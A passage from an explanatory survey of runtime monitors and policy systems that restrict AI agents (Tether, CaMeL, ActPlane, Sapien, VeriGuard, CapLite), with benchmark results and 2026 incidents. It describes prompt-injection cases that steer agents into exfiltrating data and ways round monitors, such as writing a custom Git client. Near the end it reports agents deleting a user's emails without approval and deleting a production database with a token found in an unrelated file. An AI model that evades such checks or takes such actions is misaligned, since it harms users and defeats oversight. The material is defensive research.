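| 3. Upload the report | uploadNet(report, GitHub) | Sensitive → Sensitive | denied |

The first and third commands produce the same abstract action, but the label changes between them. If the agent first copies the inventory through ten temporary files, each file gets the inventory's label, so the same rule still works. A report copied from a public template remains Public, so the agent can upload it.

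The simplified rule leaves a gap, because the agent could read the inventory and type its contents into an upload. Sistla and colleagues' fuller rule therefore looks at the context as well:

label(context) ⊔ label(file) ≤ Public

This rule blocks even the harmless "all checks passed" report, because the context becomes Sensitive as soon as a script that has read the inventory prints its result. The policy's author could add GitHub to a list of approved hosts, but then the rule would let the inventory through too. Security systems often include an action that lowers a label after a suitable check. Sistla and colleagues left out such an action because their test policy didn't need it, but they say it would be easy to add.

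### What the proofs establish

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules and many exceptions, so it would be easy to leave a loophole in it. They wrote the policy language inside Lean, a programming language in which software can check mathematical proofs. An author describes a bad state and then tries to prove that no sequence of allowed actions can reach it:

for every sequence of actions a, ¬bad(state after a)

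A language model writes either a proof that the bad state can't be reached or a sequence of actions that reaches it. The model may make mistakes, but Lean rejects invalid proofs.

One example is the invariant that the agent's context never contains Secret data. Only two actions, read and recvNet, raise the context's label, and the policy denies both when the source is Secret. If the context starts at Sensitive or below, joining it with another label at Sensitive or below can't make it Secret. So no single step breaks the invariant, and by induction no sequence of steps does. The full proof also has to show that Secret data can't lose its label.

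Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for sequences of any length:

| Invariant | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided the context starts without any. |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays on local hosts, and Sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services. |
| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host. |
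| Host allowlist | If a task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent contacts only those, local hosts and the application's services. |
| System integrity | The agent can't change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions. |
| No tainted escalation | The agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data. |
| No tainted protected edits | After seeing such data, the agent can't change any protected file except caches. |

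These proofs are about abstract actions, so they apply to a real computer only if Isolate translates system calls correctly. If a program moved data without Isolate recording it, the destination's label would be too low, and the monitor could approve an upload that the proof seems to rule out. Adversarial testing exposed such gaps, which Sistla and colleagues then closed.

The guarantee also depends on the Linux kernel, the tracing software, the disposable file layer, the proxy and Lean. The kernel alone is much larger than the operating system that Anderson judged too big to verify.

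Someone also has to choose the starting labels. The policy treats a file as Public unless its path matches a listed pattern. If a user saves a password in a text file whose path matches none of the patterns, the proofs still hold, but they don't protect the password.

### How Tether performed

Sistla and colleagues replayed two sets of recorded runs in which agents did coding tasks, with or without a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5, decides whether each command may run. They tested Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

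| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Benign runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 74 false positives had three causes:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file, such as the system's list of user accounts, although the task didn't request it. Sometimes this happened while the agent was installing a package.
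- In 17 runs, the agent used a command that opened secret or sensitive files, such as a text search of the whole disk. Tether assumed that the agent had seen their contents and blocked what it did next.
- In 7 runs, the agent contacted a host that the task hadn't declared.

Sistla and colleagues consider it correct to refuse the edits and the undeclared hosts, since the policy forbids both, though a user whose package fails to install might see the refusal as a mistake. The other 17 runs, about 1 percent of all benign runs, were refused only because of over-approximation.

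Auto Mode compared better with Tether in the larger set than in the smaller one. In the smaller set, Auto Mode with Tether's policy missed 35 of 199 harmful runs and blocked 14.7 percent of benign ones, compared with 2.3 percent for Tether. In the larger set, it missed 2 of 145 harmful runs and blocked 1.7 percent of benign ones, compared with 5 percent for Tether. A company doing work like that in the larger set might prefer Auto Mode if it can accept an occasional miss. But Auto Mode didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run.

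Tether's false positive rate may be higher on new tasks. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on runs from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much benign work. They also set the labels and permitted hosts for each task based on its description.

The perfect score covers only runs in which every action took place in the foreground, Isolate could trace it, and Tether had a model of its effects. The researchers excluded runs that they couldn't replay to the end, that needed outside services they couldn't imitate, or that used databases or background processes. They also excluded runs whose harm lay only in content. For example, an agent that adds a security hole to a source file makes the same system calls as one that fixes a bug in it.

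According to Sistla and colleagues, 28.2 percent of runs in one set and 22.1 percent in the other require a judgement about content, which no system-level rule can make. These percentages appear to cover only the replayable runs left out of the main test. In another 36.3 and 71.5 percent, respectively, Tether could at least have intervened by blocking every background process and database connection, but this would also stop legitimate uses.

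The prototype isn't ready for everyday use either. Its tracing tool slowed the experiments considerably, and it can read encrypted web traffic only when the researchers imitate the server at the other end.

### Replacing the shell with an interpreter

A developer can avoid hidden effects by not giving the agent a shell. In the CaMeL design (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the agent acts only through a program written in a restricted form of Python. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the program without ever seeing the data. The quarantined model reads files, emails and web pages, but can't call tools.

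For the inventory, the program might look like this:

```
inventory = read_file("servers.csv")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize this", inventory)
upload(summary, "api.github.com")
```

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value depends on. This record links `summary` to `inventory`, so a policy can refuse the upload even though a model has rewritten the text. The privileged model hasn't seen the inventory, so a policy can still allow a report that doesn't depend on it. Tether can't distinguish reports that depend on the inventory from those that don't once the inventory has entered the agent's context.

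The design also protects against prompt injection. A malicious comment in a file can't add an upload to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the file. The comment can still affect which planned branch the program takes or change a value, such as the text of a summary. CaMeL relies on its policies to catch harmful changes to values.

The disadvantage is that the privileged model has to write code for data it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add exact output formats to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. They then tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. They set no policies, so the results show the effect of the design alone. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude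 Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Labels can also get lost when one CaMeL agent gives work to another. In an example from Peters-Gill and colleagues, a coordinating agent asks a database agent for information about job applicants, then asks a notification agent to send a summary to a coworker. Someone has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The summary contains this instruction, and the notification agent treats the whole message as a request from its user. Its privileged model therefore writes a program that also sends the data to the outside address, even though each agent follows CaMeL's design correctly.

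The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. This lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python make it hard to prove anything about a program in advance, and recommends a language designed for security. In Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, the agent writes programs in Haskell, where a function's type shows what effects it can have. One of their agents compiles bibliographies and may write only entries that come from a trusted database. The ordinary function for writing files has the wrong type, so any program that uses it fails type checking and never runs. In a test on 100 topics, none of this agent's 925 citations had a made-up author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got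 19 of 1,002 wrong.

ELBA can also track labels while a program runs. Unlike CaMeL, it lets a model read untrusted data and then continue to call tools, but with fewer permissions. Zhou and colleagues compared the two systems on 21 AgentDojo tasks in the messaging program Slack, using four models:

| System | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 13–17 | 4–6 |
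| ELBA | 14–18 | 8–10 |

ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever it needs to react to new data. With policies enabled, both systems completed fewer than half of the tasks.

These systems work best when every tool has a known effect, but a coding agent needs to run compilers, package managers and test suites that other people wrote. If CaMeL had a tool for running shell commands, its interpreter could track the text going into and out of the tool, but not the files the command changed.

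### Compiling rules into the operating system

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the agent keep its shell and, like Sistla and colleagues, check what programs do at the level of the operating system. Their monitor, ActPlane, compiles rules into checks inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It applies these checks as each operation happens, rather than running commands in a disposable layer first.

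Zheng and colleagues began with the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. In 64 popular projects, they found 1,361 rules about what an agent should or shouldn't do:

| What a monitor needs in order to check the rule | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| A judgement about reasoning, communication or style | 17% |
| The contents of a file | 38% |
| A single operation, such as deleting a file | 29% |
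| Several operations, as in "run the tests before committing" | 16% |

ActPlane covers the last two groups, 607 rules in all. Most of the rules don't name the exact commands or files they apply to. "Run the tests", for instance, means a different command in each project. ActPlane therefore has an agent read the project and write the precise rule. For a project in Python, the rule about tests could be:

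```
kill exec "git" "commit"
  if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
  since write "**/*.py"
```

This rule stops the agent from committing its code unless the test program has finished successfully since the last change to a Python file. It applies even if a script makes the commit, because the kernel still has to start the Git program.

To enforce rules about data, ActPlane attaches labels to programs, files and network addresses. A program that reads a file of passwords receives that file's label and passes it on to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can then block any program with that label from connecting to the internet.

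An agent that writes its own rules could try to weaken them, so the kernel lets it add restrictions but not remove those it inherited from the user or another agent. If an attacker controls the agent, only the inherited rules offer reliable protection.

Rule authors must also choose a response. `block` refuses an operation before it happens, whereas `kill` ends the program afterward, so only `block` is suitable for invariants about irreversible operations.

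The checks are fast. With 32 rules loaded, they added 1.9 percent to the running time of a recorded agent session. Compiling the Linux kernel, which involves far more file operations, took up to 8.4 percent longer with as many as 100 rules.

However, a rule about the program `git` depends on the program's name, so an agent could avoid it by writing its own Git client, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. ActPlane would still detect the client's file changes and network connections, but only a rule about those effects could stop the client.

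Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 38 rules. For each rule, a model generated five runs, three that broke the rule and two that followed it. They compared ActPlane with three guards that check only tool calls, and counted a violation as resolved if the agent complied after the guard intervened.

| Guard | Violations resolved (of 114) | Compliant runs handled correctly (of 76) |
|---|---|---|
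| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which puts labels on tool data | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

Overall, ActPlane handled 75.8 percent of runs correctly, and the other three handled between 45 and 49 percent. The difference came mainly from runs in which the violation was hidden inside a script or behind a harmless-looking command. The tool-level guards handled almost none of these runs correctly.

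ActPlane did about as well on a set of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks that invited unsafe actions. Without it, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of the tasks, and ActPlane prevented this in 78 of them. In the other 28, the harm was in a message or the contents of a file, or happened inside a service that the kernel checks didn't cover. ActPlane also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks the agent had handled safely without it.

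Many of ActPlane's mistakes came from the rules themselves. In the test with 38 rules, it wrongly interfered with 18 compliant runs, 17 of them because the model had written a rule too broadly. It also missed some violations because rules were too narrow.

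## Who writes the rules when the tasks are not known in advance?

Even if a monitor can track what an agent does inside every script, someone still has to decide what the agent may do there. For a general-purpose assistant, that depends on the request. In the example from Tiffany and colleagues, the assistant has to send money when asked to "refund the person who sent me money last week" but must not send any when asked to summarize an inbox.

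Adding conditions to a fixed rule about payments helps little. A cap of $100 would still let a thief take $100, and a list of approved recipients would exclude anyone the user has never paid before. The right recipient depends on the request and on last week's transactions, and the author of a fixed rule knows neither. The alternative is to write a new policy for every request. No company could have a security expert do that, so researchers have used language models to write the policies.

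### A new policy for each request

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed this approach under the name Conseca. When a request arrives, a language model reads it together with the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts. In the prototype, this context included email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of any email or file. The model then writes a policy that states, for each tool, whether the agent may use it, what its arguments must look like, and why. Ordinary code checks every call against this policy. An attacker's email can still mislead the agent, but it can't change the policy, because the model that writes the policy never reads the email.

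In one example, a user called Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deleting emails. It permits sending them if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com and the subject contains "urgent". Even this short policy has mistakes. It blocks a reply with the subject "Re: Server down", even if the matter is urgent. It would also accept an address ending in "@work.com.attacker.net", because the printed pattern matches "@work.com" anywhere in the address.

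Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks with an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Policy | Tasks completed (average of five trials) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |

They also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. The test was small and used only one attack, but Google Cloud now uses the design in its agent platform, according to UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

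Conseca checks each call without regard to earlier ones, so it can't handle the refund well. The model has no information about who sent the money when it writes the policy, so the policy has to permit payments to anyone or to no one.

### Policies that refer to what the agent has learned

Sapien, the monitor that Tiffany and colleagues presented in October 2026, also has a model write a policy for each request. The model, called the policy generator, sees only the request and the tools' documentation. Its policies describe whole sequences of calls, so a later step can depend on the result of an earlier one. The language extends regular expressions, the notation programmers use for patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters:

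- `a . b` permits a call to `a` followed by a call to `b`.
- `a + b` permits either call, and `a*` permits any number of calls to `a`.
- `a || b` permits both in any order. If `a` and `b` stand for longer sequences, the agent can switch back and forth between them.
- `a@x` stores the call's arguments and result under the name `x`.
- `PREDICATE(f)` requires an argument to pass the test `f`, a Python function that the generator also writes.
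- `defer(g)` leaves a hole in the policy for the generator to fill during the run.

For the refund, the generator could write the following policy, where `received` stands for last week's incoming payments in the stored list:

```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender),
           amount=PREDICATE(is_amount))

def is_sender(value):
    return any(t.sender == value for t in received(past))

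def is_amount(value):
    return any(t.amount == value for t in received(past))
```

The monitor allows a call if the trace, with that call added, is the beginning of a sequence the policy permits. Suppose Ann sent the user $50 last week and nobody else sent anything:

| Proposed call | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Send Ann $50 | refused | The agent hasn't listed the transactions yet. |
| List the transactions | allowed | The policy starts with this step. |
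| Send Eve $50 | refused | Eve sent no money last week. |
| Send Ann $500 | refused | Nobody sent $500 last week. |
| Send Ann $50 | allowed | Both tests pass. |
| Send Ann $50 again | refused | The policy contains only one payment. |

A policy for the inbox summary would contain only tools for reading email, so the monitor would refuse every payment.

The refund policy above still has a gap because it tests the recipient and the amount separately. If Eve had sent one cent in the same week, an agent under her control could send her Ann's $50. The generator could close the gap by requiring a single incoming payment, but the monitor would then block the refund whenever two people had paid. In that case the request is ambiguous, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien permits every action that fits an ambiguous request.

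Sapien enforces a policy by turning it into an automaton, much like Schneider's monitors but with stored values attached to each state. Sometimes a call fits the policy in more than one way. In one example, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from a company called Acme and to answer a question from Bob. Both jobs start with a search of the inbox, and the policy doesn't fix the search terms, so when the agent searches for "Bob", the monitor keeps two possibilities open, one for each job. The monitor drops one when the agent forwards a message that fits only the other. It refuses a call only if the call fits none of the remaining possibilities.

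Holes are for requests such as "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". At first, the agent is allowed only to fetch that page. The generator then reads the page and writes a policy for its tasks, which Sapien inserts into the hole. This exposes the generator to outside text. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the process still respects the user's wishes, because the user chose to have the page determine the tasks, as if they had pasted it into the request. Anyone who can edit the list could add a malicious task without prompt injection. The argument is weaker for a request like "follow the instructions in this notice" if a stranger wrote the notice.

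Some conditions need judgement. If the user wants a summary of a file emailed to Alice, code can check that the agent has read the file and is sending one email to Alice, but not that the email is a faithful summary. The policy can leave that check to a language model that receives only the file and the proposed email and answers yes or no. An attacker who fools this model can change the text of the email but not its recipient.

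### How well Sapien works

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on AgentDojo and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks across 32 real applications. They compared it with an agent that had no policy and with a tool allowlist that a model wrote for each task. In every run, the same model acted as both agent and policy generator.

Most security tests plant an injection and count how often the agent obeys it, which mixes the effect of the policy with the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assume that the attacker already controls the agent. For each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal, they ask whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the goal:

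1. If the goal requires a tool that the policy completely forbids, they count the attack as ruled out.
2. If the policy permits the attack sequence that AgentDojo supplies for the goal, they count the attack as successful.
3. In other cases, a language model that knows the policy searches for a permitted sequence that achieves the goal.
4. If the search finds nothing, the researchers decide by hand.

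They also assume that the attacker fools every check judged by a model, and that a hole permits everything if the attacker supplied the text that fills it.

| Attacks | Ruled out by the allowlist | Ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, all 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32% | 65% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 23–35% | 63–85% |

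With no policy, a hijacked agent can do anything, so that column would be zero throughout. The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attackers' goals there require a tool that the task doesn't need. For Toolathlon, the researchers wrote goals that use the task's own tools. In one case, the agent has to write up interview feedback, so the policy has to let it write that file, and the attacker wants it to change a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation to hire.

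On each benchmark, in more than 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, only the meaning of a text separated the attack from the task. Most of the others on Toolathlon came from loose policies, such as one that named the right folder but not the right file. On AgentDojo, one policy misnamed a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Checking the policy against the tool's documentation would have caught this error.

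Sapien had little effect on utility. With it, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than without a policy, depending on the model. On 20 Toolathlon tasks with four models, the agent succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy. The allowlist did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon, although it can't restrict how the agent uses a permitted tool. Its generator had to allow or forbid each tool for the whole task, so it often withheld the sensitive ones. In an AgentDojo task where the user wanted the agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, the allowlist forbade sending email because the user hadn't mentioned it. The list asked for a reply, so the task failed. Sapien left a hole and later permitted an email only to the list's sender.

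The main drawback is that tasks take longer. Writing the policy took 148 seconds for an average Toolathlon task, and the whole task took 679 seconds, compared with 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took up about two-thirds of the total time.

When Sapien wrongly blocked a task, the generator had usually made a wrong guess about data it couldn't see:

- A user asked for the "London Luxury Hotel", and the policy required exactly that name, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".
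- A user wanted to change a standing order for rent. The bank's records stored it as a one-time payment, so a model-judged check rejected the update.
- Some policies left out a reading tool that the agent turned out to need.

If the generator had read the database, it would have avoided the first mistake, but it would also have read anything an attacker had put there. Tsai and Bagdasarian call this a fundamental limitation of the approach.

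### Translating a policy that already exists

Hospitals, airlines and banks already have written policies, and many of their rules apply whatever the user asks for. These rules need to be translated into code, which language models can do cheaply. Zheng and colleagues had a model translate all 607 rules that ActPlane can check. Each translation cost about 3 cents, compared with an estimated $11 for an engineer, and all compiled after at most one retry.

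A rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning, as ActPlane's wrongful blocks showed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same pattern across many studies. When models translate English into temporal logic, more than 90 percent of their formulas are well formed, but far fewer have the intended meaning.

Mondl and colleagues built a translator with two kinds of check. One model writes rules in Cedar, and Cedar's analysis tools check them. Another model then compares the rules with the original text. The first model receives any reported problems and revises the rules.

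Mondl and colleagues tested automatic translation on MedAgentBench, where agents work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so they used one that Hong, She and colleagues (2026) created for it in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. Hong and colleagues had turned 23 of the policy's 88 rules into code by hand. The automatic translation covered more of the policy, but the text lacked some necessary details, so Mondl and colleagues had another model copy them from the hand-written code.

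They then applied the rules to recorded runs. The table leaves out runs in which the agent only looked things up:

| Recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 253 of 259 |
| Hostile tasks | 99 of 99 |

Mondl and colleagues present these figures as evidence of coverage and did not measure utility. But rules that block nearly every change in both ordinary and hostile tasks do little to separate good actions from bad ones. A hospital that used these rules with these agents would have had an assistant that could read records but almost never update them.

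### What a proof about the rules can show

*VeriGuard* goes further and proves that the code does what its specification requires. In this system, which Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) built at Google, a model turns a security request into two things. One is a policy function, which decides whether to allow an action. The other is a contract, which lists conditions that must be true before and after the function runs. The system then refines them in three stages:

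1. A model looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading.
2. A model writes test cases, and the system corrects the function until it passes them.
3. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function fulfils the contract. If the proof fails, the error or counterexample goes back to the model.

In logical notation, the verifier has to prove

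{before} function {after}

which means that if the first condition holds when the function starts, the second holds when it finishes. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input.

Suppose the request is "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". The model writes a function that checks every address in the "To" field, and a contract requiring the function to allow an email only if every address in that field belongs to the company. Nagini can prove that the function satisfies the contract. But if the email tool also has a "Cc" field, the agent can still send company data to anyone by copying them. The proof is correct, but the function and the contract both omit the "Cc" field, which is likely when both come from the same reading of the request.

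The function's inputs can also be wrong. VeriGuard uses a model to extract them from the agent's text while the agent is working. In one example from its instructions, a message is addressed to one person by email address and to another only by name, and the model is supposed to return an address for both. If it guesses a company address for someone who uses an outside one, the proven function approves the email.

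VeriGuard performed well in tests. On a benchmark about access to hospital databases, it made no mistakes. On one about web tasks, it caught at least 99 percent of violations, though 5 to 9 percent of its refusals were wrong, depending on the model. On a third benchmark, about half of the attacks succeeded against an agent without a defence, and none did with VeriGuard. But the attack success rate had already fallen to zero before the system added formal verification, so we can't tell from this benchmark what the proofs contribute.

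Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking that the generated contract matches what they meant. The proofs for Tether depend on its policy in the same way. Nobody has a method for proving that the translation from intent to rules is correct, and it is hard to see how a complete one could exist, because the user's intent does not exist in any form that software could compare with the rules.

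### Checking the rules against what people meant

The most direct way to check the rules is to compare them with the original policy clause by clause. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) automated this check in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their system turned 714 sentences from software requirements documents into access rules, wrote each rule back out as an English sentence, and asked a model whether the original sentence stated that rule.

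Such a check can find errors that checks of form miss. Suppose a sentence lets a user see only a patient's medical identifier, but the rule gives access to the whole record. The rule is still well formed. Habib and colleagues tested both kinds of check on 120 rules deliberately broadened in this way. Checks on the structure of the policy found 11, and translating the rules back found 109. Back-translation also wrongly flagged about 2.3 percent of correct permissions.

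The researchers judged 95.7 percent of the original translations faithful and found errors in the other 31 sentences. Back-translation, together with a few simple checks for missing rules, flagged 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of those 31. Three of the five missed errors had dropped a condition, which can turn "may edit until registration closes" into "may edit". The extra checks matter because back-translation starts from the rules, so it can't reveal a rule that the translator left out.

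Habib and colleagues also loaded the finished rules into an access control system and sent it 390 requests. The system gave the expected answer every time, which shows that it enforces the rules it has, including the incorrect ones.

Counterexamples help when the problem lies in the original policy rather than in its translation. Tiffany and colleagues' search for permitted attacks could supply them before a policy goes into use. A reviewer who sees that the rules would let the agent send Eve $50 is more likely to notice the gap than one who reads two Python functions. But the search can only look for harms that someone has listed.

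Replaying past runs is better at finding rules that are too strict. In Mondl and colleagues' replay, two rules fired 416 times each. One required the agent to restate the patient's identity before changing a record, and the other required it to get confirmation. Someone who knows the hospital can decide whether the rules are right and the agents have to change, or the rules demand too much. The replay can't settle this, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation. It also can't show how the rules will work on tasks nobody has tried yet.

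These checks suit a fixed policy, which a company can review for weeks before using it. A policy for a single request has no past runs, and the user is waiting. Sapien has the generator review its own draft against a checklist. Conseca can show the user the policy and the reasons for it, then ask for approval, but users who are asked many times a day may stop reading. In *Environment Steering* (2026), which describes another system that generates policies for each task, people checked the policies by hand. That is possible for a benchmark but not for millions of requests, and the paper says some of its policies may still be too strict or too permissive.

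### Is it circular to let one model restrict another?

Language models may be too unreliable to act without supervision, but Tiffany and colleagues give two reasons why one that writes the rules should be more reliable than the agent. The rule generator reads no outside text unless the user has delegated part of the task, so an attacker otherwise has no way to reach it. It also has a short, well-defined job, whereas an agent can drift or improvise over hundreds of steps.

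The first reason applies strongly to prompt injection but not to honest misunderstanding. When the same model acts as agent and generator, it may misread a request the same way in both roles, and the policy will then permit the agent's mistake. Habib and colleagues' results suggest that using different models would help somewhat. A judge from another model family found 24 of the 31 translation errors, the model that had made the translations found 26, and the two together found 27.

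The second reason depends on how good the model is. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested several defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. In each defence, the agent's own model writes something that code then enforces:

| Defence | What the model writes | Models on which attacks succeeded (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | rules for individual tool calls | 14 |
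| IPIGuard | a plan showing which calls depend on which | 13 |
| DRIFT | a planned sequence of calls and limits on their arguments | 11 |

Even when there was no attack, Progent's rules lowered the share of tasks completed from 59 to 44 percent, so they were too strict as well as too loose. Progent updates its rules after each tool call, which gives injected text a chance to influence them. But attacks also got through IPIGuard, whose model writes its plan before reading any results, so keeping the model away from outside text isn't enough if it writes a poor plan. Larger models in the study didn't write better rules, although the largest had only 35 billion parameters. These failures show that the approach can't make a weak model safe, but they don't carry over directly to Sapien's results, which came from much more capable models.

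Xu and colleagues' own system, CapLite, does not let the model decide what to permit. Code uses the tools' documentation to identify which arguments determine whom or what an action affects, such as recipients and amounts. Before reading any outside text, the model plans every action that would change anything. The monitor then allows each action only if the user's request contains the exact values of those arguments or the user confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

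A drawback is that CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm the refund's recipient, because the user wrote "the person who sent me money last week" instead of "Ann". Xu and colleagues counted such cases as failures because their test had no user to answer. These cases were a small part of the failures, and most of the rest came from poor planning by the small models. Under attack, CapLite's agents completed 29 percent of tasks, compared with 50 percent for agents without a defence.

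*ROPE* (2026) gives the model a smaller role than Sapien does but a larger one than CapLite. In a single call, a model reads only trusted text and identifies the sources that the user pointed the agent to. Code then checks that each sensitive value comes from a permitted source. For the refund, such a rule could accept a recipient from the bank's transaction list but not from an email.

A company can add fixed rules to generated policies. Sapien assumes that the user is entitled to whatever they ask for, so the company needs these rules to block requests it doesn't want to allow. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine generated policies with rules written by experts, and to ask the user before risky actions such as unlocking a door. If the monitor allows a call only when both sets of rules permit it, a bad generated policy can't let the agent exceed a fixed limit such as Brooker's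 one refund per order, but it can still permit any harm within that limit.

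## When were the rules too weak to prevent harm?

In the incidents and experiments that companies and researchers reported in 2026, rules failed to prevent harm for four main reasons:

- The rule existed only in the agent's prompt.
- The agent had credentials that allowed more than the rule's author assumed.
- The harmful action took place where no monitor checked it.
- The agent obeyed the rule and still caused the harm its author wanted to prevent.

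A single incident can have several of these causes.

### Rules that existed only in the prompt

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, connected her main inbox to an AI agent called OpenClaw. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but in the much larger main inbox it started deleting emails without asking. Yue described watching it "speedrun deleting your inbox" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page lists only an attempt to delete them.

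The likely cause is the size of the inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains that when a long session fills the model's context, OpenClaw compresses the earlier text to make room. If the compressed text leaves out an instruction, the model no longer receives it. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but she said she might have missed one.

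Under either explanation, a monitor could have prevented the deletions by blocking the agent from archiving or deleting any email without Yue's approval, much as the airline rule requires a check before a cancellation. The monitor would have to receive the approval directly from Yue and store it outside the prompt, where compression can't remove it. She wanted to review the suggestions anyway, so the rule would have added little work for her. But the same rule would make an agent almost useless if it were supposed to clear out junk mail unattended.

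One incident can't show how often prompt rules fail. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested such rules in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track projects and IT requests. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version of a monitor they also tested.

The researchers wrote 71 tasks, nearly all of which required the policy to restrict something. For example, an agent might have to summarize one project's issues using a credential that also opens many other projects. They tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, in three set-ups. The first had a minimal prompt, the second added six rules about handling data, and the third added a monitor between the agent and its tools. This monitor can refuse a call, narrow a search, or remove protected data from a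 result before the model receives it. The study had 3,621 trials in total, including some further comparisons on a single model.

| Outcome (share of trials) | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| The answer contained an exact protected value | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent made a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
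| At least one of these three failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did permitted work without a failure or leak | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt rules made the agents' answers more discreet, but they had little effect on what the agents read or changed. A company that checked only the answers would have thought the rules worked much better than they did.

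The monitor reduced the share of requests that the agents fulfilled, partly because the policy blocked or postponed the whole request in 12 tasks. On the 54 tasks where the policy allowed the work but restricted some of the data or changes, agents with the monitor did what the user asked in 71.7 percent of trials. Only five tasks needed no restriction, so the study can't show how often the monitor would disrupt ordinary work.

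Some scenarios had more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues weighted every scenario equally, the monitor reduced failures by 41 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 28 to 55). That is less than the difference in the table but still large.

### Credentials that allow more than the rule assumes

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the project had explicit safety rules. The agent's instructions also told it never to run destructive or irreversible commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them.

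The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it had a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

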